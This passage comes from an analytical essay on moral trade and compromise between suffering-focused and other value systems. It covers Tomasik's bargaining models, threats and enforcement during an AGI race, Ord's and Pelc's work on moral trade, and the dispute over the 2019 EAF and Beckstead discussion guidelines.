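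Tomasik is more hopeful, because even agents with linear values can trade if they need different things. For example, one might want planets for their iron while another wants stars for their energy. People who put suffering first have an unusual advantage in such trades because they aren't trying to fill the universe with anything. They could give up stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled, and in return ask others to use computer programs that don't suffer, even if those programs need slightly more resources. This works well with people who aren't attached to what causes the suffering. It is harder with deep ecologists, because the ecosystems they want to preserve contain suffering.

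Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes another exception. Two parties with linear values can at most roughly double what they get by trading, even if they find a nearly perfect hybrid. But suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values resources spent on some shared good one thousandth as much as resources spent on themselves. If they all devote their galaxies to the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of something a thousandth as valuable, and ends up a thousand times better off. Preventing extreme suffering might be such a good, if Vinding is right that most people would prevent it if they had to give up little to do so. As with any public good, though, each owner would be tempted to leave the contributing to others. Governments usually solve this with taxes, and Forethought found it surprisingly hard to devise a voluntary alternative.

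### Threats

People who can bargain can also threaten. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her.

Threats can change the terms of a bargain even if nobody carries them out. Suppose the ecologists in the 80–20 race commit themselves to creating extra suffering if they have to fight and win, an outcome that the welfarists score at −50. Fighting is now worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−50) = −20 to the welfarists. If carrying out the threat wouldn't make winning any less valuable to the ecologists, fighting is still worth 80 to them, and Nash's solution moves from 33.3 for the welfarists and 88.9 for the ecologists to exactly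 20 and 96. The welfarists now get only what they could have expected from a fight without the threat, so the ecologists take all the gains from compromise.

People who care most about suffering are especially vulnerable to threats. Someone who wants more art or happiness loses some of it when a threat is carried out, but may have plenty left. For someone who thinks suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, a future that devotes 1% of its resources to suffering and the rest to happiness is slightly worse than nothing. For someone who counts only suffering, nothing good can make up for it. Threats against such people may also take few resources to make, because some bad things, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, could take far fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them.

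So a world in which everyone bargains is most dangerous for the minority that may have the most to gain from compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. They doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably ruled threats out, but they admit that they haven't studied the problem closely. Little public writing on it exists, partly because discussing threats may encourage them.

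### Holding the winner to the deal

Any agreement made during the race has to hold after somebody wins. The winner could then take 100 instead of the 60 it agreed to, and the loser could not retaliate.

Suppose that in Tomasik's example each side is equally likely to win, and that the welfarists would keep the deal if they won but the ecologists would break it. The welfarists would get 60 if they won and nothing if they lost, an average of 30, compared with the 50 they could expect from fighting. An honest side should agree to the deal only if it thinks the other side is at least two-thirds likely to keep it.

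Tomasik writes that contracts work in peaceful societies with courts, but that AI development is more like the "wild west". He calls enforcement an urgent subject for research. He suggests settling everything before anyone launches the first self-replicating space probes. If the factions agreed on one package of contents for every probe, nobody could cheat by colonizing faster. But the probes' AI systems would have to keep the same goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard to arrange. Renegotiating later would be slow, since a single round of talks across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would take 110 million years.

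Forethought's essay on early agreements proposes that rival powers grow in step, with each ready to retaliate if the other starts to pull ahead. This replaces one large temptation to break the deal with many small ones. It works only if each side can see what the other is doing, cares enough about the future, and can't win with a single surprise move. Cold War arms treaties relied on similar conditions, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides would stay vulnerable. Rivals might also build AI systems that enforce the agreement against their own makers, though nobody has tested such systems. The author considers deals between great powers the most promising kind but the hardest to bring about.

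### Moral trade today

Smaller bargains of this kind are possible now. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines the term as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they care about much more.

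Direct opponents can trade too. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the donations would cancel out, both should prefer to give the money to Oxfam. This can hold even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each then expects the two political donations to have the same net effect as $500 for their own side, and should prefer giving the combined $2,000 to Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their side.

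Such trades are rare, and Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which no contract can guarantee and even Paul may not know. Such trades could also encourage people to start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop.

In 2012 a law professor set up a website called Repledge to match donations to the Democrats with donations to the Republicans and send the money to charity. It closed before anyone could use it. Ord presumes it closed for legal reasons, since the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on whether to approve it. But the Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc writes in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that the commission eventually approved it and that the project ran out of money.

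To find out whether people would use something like it, Pelc ran two survey experiments in 2024 with 4,383 Americans in total. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they had 100 dollars to give to a political cause and had met someone who was about to give the same amount to the opposing cause. Pelc asked whether they would agree to both give the money to a charity instead. Among those asked about donations to the political parties, 86.2% said yes, as did 73% of those asked about abortion.

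Pelc then tried to make the offer less attractive. He ran the second experiment with 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the presidential campaign. He also replaced the first experiment's charities, which included a children's hospital, with the conservation of public parks. About 83% still accepted. Strong partisans were less willing than moderates (78% against 88%), which matters because they are the most likely to donate. Participants were almost equally willing whether the other person was a moderate or a committed opponent, although in theory they should gain more by neutralizing a committed one.

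Neither experiment used real money, and agreeing to give up an imaginary 100 dollars is easy, so the results show only that most people don't reject the idea outright. They are weaker evidence that trading makes opponents more tolerant. In the early draft, people who had just completed an imaginary trade were slightly warmer towards the other party, but the difference was not statistically significant. But the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that such trades may reduce polarization.

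When Pelc asked people in the first experiment for their main reservation, the most common specific answer was that the other person might not keep the deal. But on abortion, 256 of 1,122 people chose that answer, while 329 chose one of two objections on principle, either that the deal would betray their beliefs or that nobody should make deals about moral beliefs.

People became less willing if they first read that members of Congress often trade votes, although Pelc had expected this to make them more willing. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions mainly by rules and duties, and it disappeared among those who judge them mainly by results. He suggests that the comparison reminded people that they were trading something sacred.

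Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for commitments that people refuse to trade for money. According to Tomasik, offering people money for such a value tends to make them less willing to compromise, while offering a concession on one of one's own sacred values can make them more willing. Deep ecologists who would be insulted by an offer of money for their forests might therefore listen to welfarists who offered to give up something sacred of their own.

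## The AI race and the institute's own attempt at cooperation

The ecologists and welfarists in Tomasik's example have to reach a deal before one of them wins the race to AGI. In several essays from late 2013, he asked what would give real competitors the time and means to make such a deal.

### Slowing the race

A team racing to build AI has to build whatever works soonest, even if the result falls short of its own goals and ignores everyone else's. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), Tomasik argues that a slower race would be better for many value systems at once. His own worry is "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that might be able to suffer. Developers in a hurry are less likely to take precautions against them.

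The essay takes its title from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's term for prioritizing research that reduces risks over research that increases them. Tomasik applies it to society as a whole, and wants philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation to advance faster than technology. He imagines people in the Middle Ages racing to the verge of AGI. Their ideas and institutions would have improved quickly too, but less than they actually did through centuries of further experience. He also thinks faster computer hardware is probably harmful, because it could bring AGI sooner and let more groups join the race.

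Slowing down can backfire if only the cautious do it, for example if the United States slows its technology while China does not. Tomasik guesses that the harm in that case would be small compared with the benefit of slower progress worldwide, partly because American military research tends to set the pace for other countries. His guess is least convincing in a close race, where a short delay could decide who wins.

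War worried Tomasik more than economic growth did. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), he points out that countries have usually developed nuclear weapons because of international conflict, from the Second World War to the rivalry between India and Pakistan. War speeds up research and makes governments more willing to take risks and less willing to cooperate. He thought a future that began with an AGI race might be 10% worse than one that began with slow, cautious development, or even 1,000% worse.

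Tomasik (2013), in *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, therefore recommends democracy, trade, cultural exchange and, eventually, a world government that could enforce bargains. For the meantime, he borrows advice from the international relations scholar Robert Keohane. Countries should agree on clear rules with monitoring and penalties, keep permanent institutions so that each new negotiation takes less effort, and assure one another that their dealings will continue. Tomasik also wants governments to be more open with one another. He cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, because only they could convince its enemy that it was not preparing a surprise attack.

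Other proposals are meant to change what people care about. If ecologists and welfarists each came to care half about the other side's cause, they would choose roughly the policies that two equally strong factions would have bargained for, and nobody would have to hold the winner to a deal. Tomasik cites a review of 515 studies as evidence that contact makes groups more tolerant. The review found a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between contact and the absence of conflict. That correlation is modest, and it may arise because peaceful groups mix more. It is also weak evidence about generals and executives in a race, whom Tomasik particularly wanted to reach, along with the people designing AGI.

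### Governments and companies

In 2013 Tomasik thought governments would probably build the first AGI or at least control it. He reasoned that the military would not let such a threat to national security develop unchecked, unless the project moved very quickly. He pictured a contest between countries such as the United States and China, and gave only one sentence to the danger of fierce competition between companies.

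By late 2026 private companies had built the leading AI systems. Tomasik may still be right about control, because governments can restrict what companies do or take over their work. But a race between companies needs different agreements from the ones he focused on. Companies in the same country already have courts and a government above them, which rival states lack. However, competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies that want to slow down together may need official permission.

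A government could also impose the same limits on all of them. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014), Tomasik compares small groups of "rogue" developers to hockey players, who may support a rule requiring helmets even though they don't wear them when helmets are optional. Under such a rule, each developer would give up an advantage only if the others did too. Limiting developers in other countries would still require an international agreement of the kind Keohane describes.

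### What a year of work might achieve

In the same essay, Tomasik mainly tries to estimate how much suffering a person could prevent by promoting international cooperation. He multiplies a chain of probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and deliberately sets most of them low.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Humanity avoids extinction from causes other than AI | 40% |
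| It develops strong AI in the next few centuries | 20% |
| The AI takes on human values | 5% |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% |
| Nations compete to build it for their own ends | 10% |
| A full-scale effort turns the competition into compromise | 10% |
| One person-year's share of that effort | 1 in 10 billion |
| Share of future suffering that compromise prevents | 1 in 1,000 |
| The rivals' differences would otherwise have been permanent | 10% |
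| Chance of helping cooperation minus chance of harming it | 0.3 |
| **Share of future suffering prevented per person-year** | **6 × 10⁻²¹** |

A full-scale effort would mean one in every 100 working adults, about 50 million people, promoting cooperation for 200 years. Tomasik assumes that a smaller effort has a proportionally smaller chance of success.

To estimate what compromise would achieve, Tomasik imagines two superpowers with equal chances of winning the AI race. Victory for one would lead to a future with an amount of suffering X, and victory for the other, which cares slightly less about suffering, would lead to 1.02X. If they fight, the expected suffering is therefore 1.01X. He supposes that compromise would reduce this to 1.009X, or by about one part in 1,000.

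For the amount at stake, he starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10⁴⁸ years of human experience. He assumes that one part in 100,000 of this would be suffering and that colonization on such a scale has a probability of 10⁻⁸. He then allows only a 10⁻¹⁰ chance that people today really are in a position to influence so many lives:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁴⁸ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10²⁵ years of suffering

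Multiplying this by 6 × 10⁻²¹ gives 60,000 years of suffering prevented per year of work. If a year of work costs $150,000, each dollar prevents about 150 days of suffering.

The last factor in the table matters most, because it can change the sign of the answer. Tomasik supposes that a person's efforts have a 65% chance of helping cooperation and a 35% chance of harming it by the same amount. If the chance of helping is q, the result is

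200,000 × (2q − 1) years of suffering prevented per year of work

At 55% the figure drops to 20,000, and at 50% to zero. At 45%, each year of work would add 20,000 years of suffering. Tomasik's own example of well-meant harm is activists who change nuclear policy in a way that upsets deterrence. Most of his numbers are cautious, but his assumption that people do more good than harm is not, so the estimate is not really a lower bound.

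Successful cooperation could also increase suffering by making space colonization more likely. Tomasik mentions in his list of proposals that stronger governments and more surveillance would probably have this effect, because they would prevent catastrophes. In the estimate, a successful compromise prevents only one part in 10,000 of future suffering, after accounting for the 10% chance that the rivals' differences would have lasted. If the compromise also raised the probability of colonization by a larger proportion than that, it would do more harm than good by his values.

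Tomasik warned readers not to compare the figure with ordinary estimates of what charities achieve, and described his inputs as "noisy and arbitrary". If he had used 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰ for the chance that people today can influence so many lives, the answer would have been 6 billion years. If physics allows infinite computation, every second of work prevents an infinite amount of suffering in expectation, so the number no longer helps anyone choose between options. The calculation also covers only one narrow scenario, while most of the effect of promoting cooperation probably comes through other scenarios. He trusts a more general argument that cooperation will leave later generations better able to handle problems nobody can foresee today.

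### The bargain over space

In return for accepting space colonization, Tomasik wants extra precautions against suffering. At the end of the Center on Long-Term Risk version of his essay on being nice, he also asks supporters of colonization to concentrate on making it more humane and better governed, "rather than making it more likely to happen".

That is a lot to ask in return for acceptance. A small group can't stop humanity from settling space, so its consent is worth little unless it can also offer help. Most obviously, it could support work to prevent human extinction, which many people who hope for a large future consider a priority.

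In 2013 Tomasik thought that even people who care only about suffering might have reason to support some of this work. Most catastrophes would leave survivors, he argued, and the survivors would probably live in a more violent world that was worse at compromise. But in July 2015 he added a note to the essay on catastrophic risks, saying he now thought that some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, had a significant chance of killing everyone relative to their chance of only causing chaos. He therefore no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks, except those from AGI. An AGI that wiped out humanity, he reasoned, would probably colonize space anyway and spread suffering there.

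Even with the note, the essay still says that nobody should support such disasters, and that people should oppose them when doing so takes very little effort or money, because so many others care about preventing them. But Tomasik was now withholding help on a matter of great importance to the other side. In his essay on intellectual progress, he also writes that people like him would probably oppose disaster shelters, which would make colonization more likely without making it more humane. Both positions follow from his values, and both make the bargain less attractive to the people he wanted to trade with.

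### Guidelines for both sides

In 2019 the institute and its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, also offered restraint in how they wrote about the future. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that a reader might conclude that the future will be bad overall and resort to violence, ignoring everyone else's values. They expected any such violence to fail or backfire, and to ruin the reputation of people who work on s-risks.

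They asked writers who put suffering first to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks, preferably without saying how the future could be bad overall. Writers who did discuss the larger question should go "beyond academic norms" and include some of the best arguments against their own position. They should also promote compromise and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. These requests applied to everything from social media to scholarly publications. Honesty was to come first where it conflicted with cooperation.

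Nick Beckstead, who worked at the large funder Open Philanthropy, wrote matching guidelines for people on the other side. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) recommends that writers acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives. They should also point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that creating many happy future generations is very valuable. If the audience is receptive and the writer feels comfortable, they should mention ways of preventing astronomical harm. Anyone writing a major work could ask the institute's side for comments.

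Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman also endorsed them. Both documents recommend Tomasik's essay on being nice and Ord's paper on moral trade, and firmly reject violence in the name of doing good.

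In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation $1 million over two years, with Beckstead as one of the two grant investigators. Open Philanthropy said it had felt ambivalent about the foundation's work, which it thought could be counterproductive if communicated carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems".

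### Who paid for the bargain

Some effective altruists thought the terms were unequal. They argued that people who hope for a flourishing future should already want to avoid one full of suffering, so they give up little by mentioning the danger, while suffering-focused writers had to present the case against their own values. The foundation replied that both documents encouraged people to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's concerns, that balanced arguments would persuade more people anyway, and that most of the feedback had been positive.

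By Tomasik's reasoning, a concession that takes little sacrifice can still be a good part of a bargain, provided the other side values it. It is harder to tell what the concessions changed. Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors, wrote in July 2019 that his side had already been able to comment on material by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book. That was a real gain for a small group, although 80,000 Hours and Ord might have asked for comments even without any guidelines.

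The most detailed criticism came from Simon Knutsson (2019), a former researcher at the institute and by then a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University. He objected that the two organizations had worked behind the scenes to discourage the philosophical position that the future will probably contain more bad than good. Beckstead had defended nearly the opposite view in his dissertation, which the foundation's guidelines suggested citing. Knutsson also understood that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

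One incident concerned Knutsson's paper on the "world destruction argument". Critics of negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, often say it would justify destroying the world. Knutsson replied that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it could justify killing everyone to replace them with happier beings. After a journal accepted the paper, Torges asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson said no, and Torges dropped the matter. Knutsson asked the foundation to remove him from the institute's website that month, but he did not accuse its staff of bad intentions.

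Knutsson wanted to know whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. He had gathered from a conversation with one of the foundation's managers that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without them. Knutsson (2019) reports that Open Philanthropy replied by email that it had nothing to add to its grant page. He also reports that Torges first said he could not share more information, and then that the foundation did not want to discuss the issue with Knutsson.

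These replies don't prove that the grant had hidden conditions. Open Philanthropy had said publicly that it wanted the money to encourage common ground, so the grant and the guidelines clearly had related aims. But neither organization said whether Open Philanthropy had asked for silence about a particular view.

The foundation published the guidelines in December 2019. It admitted that it should have published them sooner and asked for feedback more systematically. It planned to evaluate their effects at the end of 2020 but postponed this by a few months, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*.

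Tomasik treats a value system as a single player, but nobody can sign an agreement for everyone who holds certain values. Knutsson's case shows this problem, which Tomasik's two clubs don't have. The foundation stood to gain money, contacts and goodwill, while independent writers who had not agreed to the deal would have made some of the sacrifices.

### Is it uncooperative to win converts?

The dispute also raises the question of whether people who want to cooperate with a rival value system may try to win over its supporters. Vollmer and colleagues took no position on whether moral advocacy is uncooperative in general. Tomasik's essay on gains from compromise discusses the example of a campaigner against the death penalty. People persuaded by good arguments end up better informed, which most of them would welcome, so campaigning may not be zero-sum even though each convert strengthens one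 side and weakens the other.

Tomasik therefore distinguishes legitimate persuasion, such as evidence, logic and clear thought experiments, from underhanded methods, such as misleading images, ominous music and smears. If two groups both use underhanded methods, they would do better to make a deal like the one between Ord's opposing donors. But groups that improve the debate may benefit society by continuing, even if they win equal numbers of converts.

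The distinction depends on what the listener accepts. Tomasik imagines a farmer, Joe, who believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind, even with sound arguments. By this standard, persuading Joe harms him. Tomasik answers that opponents of slavery are so much more powerful that any compromise would be over 99% on their side, or that they could offer Joe a couple of shirts to hear them out. This is an odd defence of abolition, and it would work equally well for a powerful majority with a bad cause.

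The distinction also leaves out the people whose side loses a supporter. An ecologist who becomes a welfarist after reading a good book may be glad of the change, but the remaining ecologists have less bargaining power. They benefit overall only if they value open debate enough to make up for that loss. Many people do value it, so honest advocacy is compatible with cooperation, though rivals still have reason to dislike it when it works.

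By this standard, the request to present opposing arguments is the most defensible part of the 2019 guidelines, because it makes persuasion fairer. The advice to avoid saying that the future could be bad overall is harder to justify, because it keeps a serious argument from readers who might want to hear it. Fear of violence is a good reason to present such an argument carefully, but a weaker reason to discourage scholars from making it, especially when a funder with a stake in the question is paying one of the parties.

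### From moral factions to AI systems

The institute shifted from public moral advocacy to technical research. By 2020 its main priority was cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI, and its second was malevolence, including how AI systems might develop the goal of causing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk budgeted $1.83 million for 2021, about 64 times what the institute had spent in 2014.

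Much of this research concerns bargains that fail even though both sides would prefer a deal. Two AI systems might disagree about what division is fair, each insisting on its own, or start with incompatible beliefs about who would win a fight. The institute's researchers studied the problem with game theory and with experiments in which several programs learn by trial and error while interacting. They thought AI developers could reduce the danger by coordinating on certain features of their systems in advance. This approach still depends on competing developers being willing to cooperate, as Tomasik's proposals did in 2013.

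In 2025 and 2026 the institute was still working on these questions, and on Oesterheld's idea of cooperation between agents who never meet. In March 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk fund paid 1,200 pounds for research on how advanced AI agents might interact in this way. A month earlier, it had paid 5,000 dollars for a project modelling the conditions required for specific harmful scenarios.
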